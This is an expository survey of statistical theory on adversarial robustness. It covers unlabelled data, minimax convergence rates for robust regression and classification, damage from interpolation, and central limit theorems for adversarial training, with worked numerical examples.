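Most of the extra examples do not need labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proves that in Schmidt and colleagues' normal model, self-training reaches high robust accuracy with as many labels as clean accuracy requires. Self-training fits a classifier to the labelled examples, uses it to predict labels for the unlabelled inputs, and then applies the robust rule as if those predictions were true. If 1% of them are wrong, the average of the yᵢxᵢ shrinks by about 2% but hardly changes direction. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) shows that the number of unlabelled inputs required matches, up to a constant factor, the number of labelled examples required without self-training.

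*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reverses the order by first estimating the line through the two means from unlabelled inputs alone, then using one labelled example to determine which end is positive. In the table's setting, this line is easy to find because the inputs have a variance of about 3,095 along it and 23 in every perpendicular direction.

The total number of inputs still has to grow. Labelling the extra inputs could only make learning easier, so the lower bound of order ε²√d/log d applies to labelled and unlabelled inputs together. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) proves a similar gap between clean and robust learning for a broader family of models.

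*A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) shows that the saving in labels can be arbitrarily large even in the distribution-free setting, where the data need not be normal, given as many unlabelled examples as a fully supervised method would need labelled ones. Ordinary PAC learning has no such gap between the numbers of labels that supervised and semi-supervised methods need.

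Carmon and colleagues' clearest experiment used SVHN, whose large extra training set let them compare adding images with and without labels. Adding the images without labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, within one point of the gain from using the labels. On CIFAR-10, where they made no such comparison, they added 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection and beat the best robust accuracy of the time by more than five points.

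### When more data widens the gap in clean accuracy

More data brings a robust model closer to its own target, but the model may then fall further behind a standard model on clean inputs. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that this can happen in the normal and Bernoulli models under maximum-norm attacks. They also identify whether and when more data starts to narrow the gap, and find the same effect in experiments with linear regression.

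In Dan and colleagues' simulation setting with s = 0.5, the best robust rule uses only the first coordinate and has a clean error of 27.4%, while the best clean rule uses all 50 coordinates and has a clean error of 17.8%. The two learners' clean errors are equal before they see any data, because both can only guess, and differ by 9.6 percentage points with unlimited data.

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that the robust model's own clean error can also rise with more training examples. In the earlier one-input example, with class means of 1 and −1 and unit noise, the best robust rule at ε = 1.2 ignores the input. The rule that moves the estimated mean towards zero by ε still uses the input whenever that estimate exceeds 1.2, which has a probability of 34% with 4 examples and 2% with 100. If the rule guesses at random whenever it ignores the input, its expected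 clean error rises from 38% with 4 examples to 49% with 100 as it approaches the best robust rule.

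## Rates without a parametric model

A linear rule has a fixed number of weights to estimate. If we know only that the target is a smooth function, the number of parameters isn't fixed, and the error usually falls more slowly than 1/√n even without an attack. An attack adds a term to the error that depends on the radius ε but not on n, and it can also make some estimators worse as the sample grows.

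### Smoothness and margin

Suppose the inputs fill the unit cube [0, 1]^d, with a density that is bounded above and away from zero. In regression, y equals m(x) plus noise, where m is an unknown function. Its smoothness is a number β. For β up to 1, it means that

|m(x) − m(z)| ≤ L‖x − z‖^β

for some constant L. For larger β, m also has bounded derivatives, and those of the highest whole order below β satisfy an inequality of this kind with the remaining exponent.

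To estimate m at a point, we can average the responses in a small cube of side h around it. For β up to 1, averaging over different inputs causes a bias of order h^β. The cube contains about nh^d examples, so the noise contributes an error of order 1/√(nh^d). The two errors balance when h is n^(−1/(2β+d)), which gives a typical error of order

n^(−β/(2β+d))

For β above 1, fitting a polynomial in each cube gives the same formula. No estimator achieves a faster rate over all functions of smoothness β. The exponent is below 1/2 for every β and shrinks as d grows. With β = 1, halving the error takes 8 times as much data in one dimension and 4,096 times as much in ten.

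Classification can be faster, because an error in the estimated probabilities matters only if it changes the predicted label. Let p(x) be the probability that input x has a positive label. The margin condition with exponent α limits how often this probability is close to one half:

probability that |p(x) − ½| ≤ t is at most C·t^α

If the estimate of p is off by about e, the predicted label can be wrong only where p is within e of one half. This happens with probability at most of order e^α, and each wrong prediction there adds at most 2e to the clean risk. The excess clean risk is therefore of order e^(1+α), or

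n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d))

This is faster than 1/√n only if αβ exceeds d/2, which is rare when there are many inputs.

### Regression under attack

Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, measure the adversarial risk of a fitted function fₙ by the average over inputs x of

max { (fₙ(x′) − m(x))² : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

This compares the prediction with m(x) instead of y, so the noise in new responses does not count. They prove that the minimax rate is

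ε^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d))

The second term is the clean rate for squared error. The first is the error due to the attack, and it remains even if the learner knows m exactly. For example, if m(x) = x on the line and ε = 0.1, the attacker can move both 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.5. Whatever the model predicts at 0.5, its squared error averaged over those two inputs is at least 0.01, or ε². Since m(x) = x has derivatives of every order, smoothness beyond β = 1 does not reduce this error.

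For the upper bound, they split the error into two parts:

fₙ(x′) − m(x) = [fₙ(x′) − m(x′)] + [m(x′) − m(x)]

The second bracket depends only on how much m varies within the attacker's reach. The first bracket is small only if fₙ is accurate at every point the attacker can reach, and a low clean risk does not guarantee that. For example, if fₙ is badly wrong at a fine grid of isolated points and right everywhere else, its clean risk is zero, but the attacker can move every input to one of the bad points.

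Their estimator divides the cube into cells and fits a polynomial around the centre of each. The cell width is of order n^(−1/(2β+d)), the same as without an attack, or ε, whichever is larger. A second version chooses the width from the data, without knowing β or ε, and its rate is worse by at most a logarithmic factor. Neither version uses adversarial training, and Peng and Yang leave open whether adversarial training attains the minimax rate. They relate their risk to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds to the clean loss a penalty for changes in the prediction under attack. With squared loss and equal weights, the expected TRADES objective minus the noise variance is between half and five times their adversarial risk.

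An attack changes the rate only if its radius exceeds a critical value. In one dimension with n = 10,000 and all constants set to 1, this value is 0.01 for β = 0.5, 0.046 for β = 1 and 0.025 for β = 2. It rises until β = 1 because smoother functions vary less within the attack radius. Above β = 1, the error added by the attack stays at ε² while the clean error keeps falling, so a smaller radius is enough to change the rate.

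The shape of the perturbation set hardly matters. An attacker who can change only one coordinate does as much damage, up to a constant, as one who can move in any direction. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024) gives a similar result for more general classes of functions, with error measured as the largest over all inputs. The minimax rate is again the clean rate plus the largest change in the true function within the perturbation set.

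### Fitting the noise

Some estimators reproduce every training response exactly and still attain the optimal clean rate. They follow a good estimate almost everywhere and jump to the observed response only very close to each training input. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove that estimators that fit the training data exactly cannot attain the optimal rate under attack. The attacker can move an input to a nearby training point, where the prediction contains that point's noise.

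For normal noise and any estimator that comes within a constant multiple of the noise level of every training response, the minimax rate becomes

ε^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + nε^d

as long as nε^d tends to zero. The new term is the order of the probability that a training point lies within reach. Once nε^d stops shrinking, the adversarial risk no longer converges to zero, and if nε^d grows faster than log n, the risk grows like log(nε^d).

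The effect of more data is easy to calculate when m is zero everywhere, the inputs are uniform on the unit interval and ε is 0.01. The attacker then chooses the training point within reach that has the largest noise. The table gives the expected square of that noise, which is a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every function that fits the data exactly.

| Sample size | Training points within reach, on average | Lower bound, in multiples of the noise variance |
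|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 13 |

Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. If m is bounded and the sample is large enough, even a model that always predicts zero has lower adversarial risk than any interpolating model.

They also find that a model avoids the problem if it fits the data only to within a tolerance of order √log n. A tolerance of order (log n)^t with t below 1/2 is too small unless the attack is very weak. But a model that fits as loosely as √log n is not interpolating in the usual sense. The largest noise value in the sample is also of order √log n, so with a large enough constant the true function itself meets this tolerance.

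The simulations used inputs distributed uniformly between −2 and 2, a noise variance of 0.5 and m(x) = x³ − x. The table gives the median adversarial risk over 100 repetitions with 80 training examples.

| Estimator | No attack | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, moved to within 0.91 of each response | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, moved to within 0.3 of each response | 0.072 | 0.489 |
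| Interpolating local polynomial | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Interpolating network with the smallest weights | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three estimators differ only at the 80 training inputs, so their clean risk is the same.

The theorem also covers adversarial training whenever it drives the robust squared loss close to zero on every example, since the model then fits every response. Peng and Yang conclude that changing the architecture cannot make an interpolating network optimally robust. Their conclusion holds for a fixed dimension and a large enough sample, but the extra term is negligible when the input has many dimensions. For 50,000 examples spread evenly over a 20-dimensional cube and a maximum-norm radius of 8/255, the expected number of training points within that radius of a new input is below 10^(−19). Such interpolation therefore cannot explain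 the robust overfitting of image classifiers unless the images are far more concentrated than the theorem assumes.

### Classification and the decision boundary

A small change in the input usually changes a smooth regression function only slightly, but it can reverse a predicted label. What matters in classification is therefore how many inputs lie close to the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues define a boundary susceptibility probability, which we can call the switch probability. It is the probability that an input lies within ε of a point where the classifier predicts the other label. Measured from the Bayes risk, the excess adversarial risk of any classifier satisfies

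½ (clean excess + switch probability) ≤ excess ≤ clean excess + switch probability

The proof considers one input at a time. If the classifier predicts the same label throughout the perturbation set, the attack cannot change the prediction, so the excess equals the clean excess. If it predicts both labels there, the attacker can always cause an error, while the Bayes classifier errs with probability min(p, 1 − p). The excess is then 1 − min(p, 1 − p), which is between one half and 1. Averaging over the inputs gives both inequalities.

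Under a Euclidean attack, and for suitable α and β, the minimax rate is the clean rate from above plus an attack term:

| Case | Attack term |
|---|---|
| αβ < 1 | ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) |
| αβ = 1 and β > 1 | ε log(e/ε) |
| αβ > 1, or αβ = 1 and β ≤ 1 | ε |

If p is smoother in some directions than in others, the clean rate depends on the harmonic mean of the smoothness values, and the attack term depends on the smallest value. For example, if the smoothness is 0.5 in one direction and 2 in the other, the harmonic mean is 0.8 and the smallest value is 0.5. Making p even smoother in the second direction improves the clean rate but leaves the attack term unchanged.

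For the lower bound, imagine that p crosses one half on a short interval, so that it is above one half on a stretch of width h and below one half on another. With smoothness β, p can differ from one half by about h^β on each stretch. A classifier has two options:

- It can follow the change of label. The inputs within ε of the switch are then open to attack, at a cost of order ε.
- It can ignore the change and predict one label throughout. It is then wrong on a stretch of width h, at a cost of order h^(β+1).

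The better option adds the smaller of ε and h^(β+1) to the risk. The two are equal when h is ε^(1/(β+1)). The margin condition allows about h^(αβ−1) intervals of this width, and multiplying that number by ε gives the attack term in the first row of the table. When αβ is above 1, the condition allows too few narrow intervals to matter, and a single switch of label already adds ε to the risk. In the middle row, the intervals have about log(1/ε) different widths, and each width adds risk of order ε.

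If β = 1, α = 1/2, ε = 0.0001 and all constants are 1, the critical width is 0.01, there are 10 intervals, and the attack term totals 0.001, ten times the radius. The attacker needs to know the classifier to do this much damage. Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Xing and colleagues for attacks that do not depend on the fitted classifier, where the attack term is only ε^(β(1+α)), or 0.000001 here.

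The classifier that attains the minimax rate fits polynomials in cells, as in regression, but the cells must be wider. The extra width removes changes in the predicted label that would cause more error under attack than leaving them out. When smoothness is the same in all directions, the cell width is the larger of n^(−1/(2β+d)) and ε^(1/(β+1)). In the example, the attack requires a width of 0.01, compared with 0.0001 in regression.

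To choose the cell widths without knowing the smoothness, Zhang and colleagues fit classifiers with many different widths on one part of the data and keep the one with the lowest adversarial error on the rest. This selection step is adversarial training over a finite list of candidates. The procedure attains the minimax rate if αβ is less than d, where β is again the harmonic mean. The proof uses a link between the variance of the loss difference and the excess risk, similar to the one that gives fast rates without an attack. The link holds here because the excess risk includes the cost of the attack, but it can fail when the excess is measured from the lowest adversarial risk.

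### Keeping the clean rate

Ignoring narrow label changes lowers the adversarial risk but raises the clean risk. Zhang and colleagues calculate the best adversarial rate when the excess clean risk may not exceed a budget b. For β up to 1 and αβ below 1, b must be at least of the order of the clean minimax rate, and the attack term becomes

| Budget for the clean excess | Attack term |
|---|---|
| b ≤ ε^(β(1+α)) | ε^(αβ) |
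| Between the two limits | ε·b^(−(1−αβ)/(β(1+α))) |
| b > ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) | ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) |

The middle row follows from the same intervals. Ignoring all label changes of width up to h adds h^(β(1+α)) to the clean risk, so the budget determines h. The classifier has to follow the remaining changes, and each one adds ε to the adversarial risk.

Their example has d = 1, β = 1, α = 1/2 and ε = n^(−1/2). The clean minimax rate is n^(−1/2). The adversarial rate is n^(−3/8), because the attack term ε^(3/4) is larger than the clean term. If the classifier must keep the clean rate, b is of order n^(−1/2). This lies between the two limits, n^(−3/4) and n^(−3/8), and the attack term is

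n^(−1/2) · n^(1/6) = n^(−1/3)

At n = 100 million, ε is 0.0001 as before, and again with all constants set to 1 the two strategies compare as follows.

| Aim | Widest change ignored | Changes followed | Clean excess | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarial rate | 0.01 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Keep the clean rate | 0.0022 | 22 | 0.0001 | 0.0022 |

Both classifiers are consistent for the Bayes risk, since both columns of risks tend to zero as n grows and ε shrinks. But the second classifier's adversarial risk is n^(1/24) times the first's. This factor grows without limit, but so slowly that it is only 2.2 even at this sample size. In this example, the conflict arises for every radius that tends to zero more slowly than n^(−2/3).

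### Experiments with small samples

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with radii ε from 0 to 0.08 and 100 repetitions. With 400 examples and one input, they compared cell widths chosen by adversarial error with widths chosen by clean error. Adversarial selection's advantage in adversarial risk grew with ε, while its clean risk rose only modestly. Under clean selection, the switch probability rose sharply. With two inputs, one of them rough, using a separate cell width for each direction helped at small radii but made little difference at large ones.

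Another simulation, with 3,000 examples, tested the trade-off curve. As the budget for clean risk increased, the adversarial risk stayed nearly constant at first, then fell, then levelled off, as the theorem predicts.

They also compared their classifier with adversarially trained networks and nearest-neighbour methods on data from 569 breast tumours. The inputs were three measurements of cell nuclei, each converted to a rank between 0 and 1. All methods used a training radius of 0.08. The table gives the test error averaged over 17 attack radii and 100 random splits.

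| Method | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| Local polynomials with adversarial selection | 6.4 |
| Network, standard adversarial training | 6.8 |
| Network, TRADES | 7.0 |
| Nearest neighbours after pruning | 8.9 |
| Robust nearest neighbour | 9.6 |

The standard errors are about 0.2 percentage points, so the advantage over adversarial training is small. Cell-based methods are practical only when the input dimension d is small, because the number of cells grows exponentially with d. The comparisons with other methods do not measure convergence rates, since the simulated samples contain only 200 to 600 examples.

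### Networks and nearest neighbours

A class of neural networks must grow with the sample size for the fitted model to approach an arbitrary smooth target. Larger networks have smaller approximation error but larger estimation error. *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* combines bounds on both errors and lets the radius vary with n. Zhang and colleagues point out that its classification result requires p to stay at least a fixed distance from one half. If p is continuous and the inputs fill the cube, p then never crosses one half, so the Bayes classifier predicts the same label everywhere. An attack cannot change that classifier's predictions, so the condition excludes the main difficulty.

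Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, replace the separate attack on each example with a second network that learns to produce perturbations. They assume that the best attack is a piecewise smooth function of the example. If d/β is below some number k for both the robust model and the attack, with d the intrinsic dimension of the inputs, the excess adversarial risk falls faster than

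n^(−2/(2+k))

As k approaches d/β, this rate approaches the clean rate for squared error. In ten dimensions with β = 1, it is close to n^(−1/6). The benchmark is the lowest adversarial risk among smooth functions, so the formula has no separate term for the risk the attack adds.

The learned attack's shortfall from the best attack shrinks at the same rate, because the attack network also grows with the sample. In the uniform-convergence argument for a fixed attack method, that shortfall did not shrink. The result requires both networks to come very close to their global optima. It also assumes that the excess adversarial risk near the optimum is at most proportional to the squared distance from it. A kink at the minimum, like the one in the earlier example of logistic regression with one input, would violate this assumption.

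Nearest-neighbour classifiers show why robust consistency can require changing the training data. Suppose the correct label is always +, but 10% of training labels are wrong, and the inputs are uniform on the unit interval. With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.01, an attacker can reach about two wrongly labelled training points from a typical input, and at least one from about 86% of inputs. More data makes this worse, as it does for interpolation in regression.

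Adversarial pruning removes the fewest training examples needed to leave every two examples with different labels more than 2ε apart. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's consistency result, mentioned earlier, relies on this step, but consistency alone does not imply a convergence rate.

### What happens as the radius shrinks

In the minimax results, the attack term vanishes only if ε tends to zero. Morris and Murray showed that, given unlimited data, the best robust classifier approaches the Bayes classifier in this limit. They measure the difference between the regions the two classifiers label + by the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from a point of either region to the other region. A small region of wrong predictions far from the boundary barely changes the clean risk but makes the Hausdorff distance large.

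They prove convergence on every bounded part of the input space if the two classes' densities, weighted by class share, cross at a non-zero slope wherever they are equal. The distance shrinks at least as fast as ε^(1/(d+2)), and they expect the true rate to be ε. The earlier example of two normal classes with a 60% share fits that expectation. Its robust boundary is at 0.203/(1 − ε), which differs from the Bayes boundary by 0.023 at ε = 0.1 and by 0.002 at ε = 0.01.

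### Allowing every classifier

If we drop the smoothness assumption and let the learner choose any measurable classifier, the lowest adversarial error on a two-class sample depends only on which positive and negative examples are at most 2ε apart. The attacker can move both examples in such a pair to the same point, so any classifier errs on at least one of them. The lowest error is therefore at least the largest number of such pairs that share no examples, divided by the sample size n. This bound is exact, because König's theorem on matchings implies that removing that many examples is enough to leave no such pair. Adversarial pruning removes exactly this many examples.

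Suppose the positive examples are at 0, 1 and 5, the negative examples are at 1.5 and 2, and ε = 0.5. The positive example at 1 is within 2ε of both negatives, but it can belong to only one pair, so the lowest adversarial error is 1/5.

For a whole distribution, the same calculation pairs probability mass instead of examples. Optimal transport finds the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, and optimal partial transport does the same but may leave some mass unpaired. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) use this connection to study how adversarial training behaves as n grows.

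They start from distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst expected loss over distributions close to the data distribution. In their version, the attacker may replace the data distribution μ with any distribution ν but pays a transport cost C(μ, ν):

min over f of max over ν of { risk of f under ν − C(μ, ν) }

If the penalty for moving an input is zero up to distance ε and infinite beyond it, the resulting problem has the same minimum risk as ordinary adversarial training over all classifiers, and the two problems share an optimal classifier. Peng and Yang note that earlier researchers used such links to derive upper bounds on the risk of adversarially trained estimators, but not the lower bounds needed to find the minimax rate.

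With so many classifiers available, the lowest adversarial error on the sample need not approach the lowest true adversarial error. In one example, the positive inputs are uniform on a line segment, the negative inputs are uniform on a parallel segment exactly 2ε away, the classes are equally likely, and the attack is Euclidean. The attacker can make the classes identical by moving every input halfway to the other segment, so the lowest true adversarial error is one half. In a random sample, no positive example is directly opposite a negative one, so all pairs with different labels are more than 2ε apart. At every sample size, some classifier therefore has zero adversarial error on the sample but a true adversarial error of at least one half.

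Kim and Kwon give an example with three equally likely classes at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where the attacker may change the coordinates by a total of at most 1. The attacker can move all three classes to the origin, where the best classifier can only guess, so its risk is 2/3. If we move the third class slightly left, the attacker can no longer make it overlap with the others and can confuse only the first two, so the lowest risk is 1/3. An arbitrarily small change in the data therefore halves the lowest adversarial risk.

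### A smoother attack cost

The jump comes from the sudden change in cost at distance ε. Kim and Kwon replace it with a cost that rises gradually, such as

(distance / ε)^q, with q > 1

As q tends to infinity, this approaches the original cost except at distance exactly ε. Consider again the two-point example, with 60% of examples at 0 and 40% at 1. The attacker's best plan is to move equal shares of both classes to 0.5, which gives a lowest risk of

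0.4 · max { 0, 1 − 2/(2ε)^q }

For q = 20, the risk rises continuously from 0 at ε = 0.518 to 0.38 at ε = 0.6. With the original cost, it jumps from 0 to 0.4 at ε = 0.5.

This repair changes the problem. An attacker gains at most 1 from an example, so moving it further than ε never helps, but shorter moves now carry a penalty too. The new risk is therefore at most the ordinary adversarial risk, so an upper bound on it does not guarantee safety against an attacker who can move examples within ε without penalty.

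With the smoother cost, Kim and Kwon prove that the optimal classifiers for successive samples have a subsequence that converges at every point to an optimal classifier for the true distribution. For two classes, they also prove that this limit is unique if each class has a density and a connected support, and if the attacker leaves some mass unpaired.

### Central limit theorems for the lowest risk

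Let Rₙ* be the lowest risk that any classifier achieves on the sample under this cost, and R* the lowest true risk. The first central limit theorem of Kim and Kwon shows that

√n (Rₙ* − expected value of Rₙ*)

converges to a normal distribution. Its variance is that of a function called the optimal potential. In effect, this is the variance of the optimal classifier's robust loss, after subtracting the attacker's cost.

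Rₙ* has normal fluctuations only if the potential is unique. In the two-point example with q = 2 and ε = 1, Rₙ* is half the share of the smaller class in the sample. If 60% of the population is positive, the smaller class is almost always the negative one, and the fluctuations are normal. If the two classes have equal shares in the population, either can be the smaller one in the sample. The true value is then 1/4, which Rₙ* can never exceed, so its fluctuations around that value cannot be normal. On average, Rₙ* is too low by about 0.2/√n.

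More generally, the expected value of Rₙ* is at most R*, because the learner chooses the best classifier for each sample. The first theorem does not bound this bias. The second theorem removes it by adding random noise from a fixed, smooth distribution to the inputs, both in the sample and in the true distribution. The lowest risk on the noised sample then has normally distributed fluctuations of order 1/√n around the lowest risk for the noised distribution. But this is the risk of a different problem, in which the learner sees only noisy inputs.

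### Why the excess risk can fall more slowly

Replacing one of n examples changes the lowest empirical risk Rₙ* by at most 1/n, so its standard deviation is at most of order 1/√n, however large the class of classifiers. But Rₙ* can fluctuate this little and still be far from the true risk. In the example of the two parallel segments, Rₙ* is 0 for every sample, while the true risk is at least one half.

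The fitted classifier's excess risk contains two other terms:

R(fₙ) − R* = [R(fₙ) − Rₙ*] + [Rₙ* − expected value of Rₙ*] + [expected value of Rₙ* − R*]

where R(fₙ) is its true risk under the attack with the smoother cost. The first central limit theorem controls only the middle bracket. The first bracket is the generalisation gap and the last is the bias, and both depend on how well the sample represents the distribution over the whole input space.

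Kim and Kwon bound the total excess risk by a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the distribution, which is the average distance one has to move probability mass to turn one into the other. This works because the smoother cost limits how quickly the optimal robust losses can change with the input. If the third moment of the inputs is finite, the expected excess risk is at most of order

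- n^(−1/2) for d = 1,
- n^(−1/2)·√log n for d = 2,
- n^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3.

The last rate reflects the gaps between sample points, since n points in a d-dimensional cube are typically about n^(−1/d) apart. In ten dimensions, a million examples give n^(−1/d) ≈ 0.25, and halving that value takes 1,024 times as much data. If the inputs are bounded and concentrated near a set of lower dimension, that dimension determines the exponent instead.

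For linear classifiers with bounded weights, the excess adversarial risk falls like 1/√n in any dimension d, and the attack adds no factor of d when the weight and attack norms are suitably chosen. This excess is relative to the best linear classifier, whereas Kim and Kwon's is relative to the best classifier of any kind.

Adding noise to the inputs should also improve the rate for unrestricted classifiers. The noise smooths every robust loss before averaging, and the argument behind the second central limit theorem then gives an excess risk of order 1/√n for the noised distribution. But the constant in this bound grows as the noise weakens, especially in high dimensions, so the bound does not give a 1/√n rate for the original inputs.
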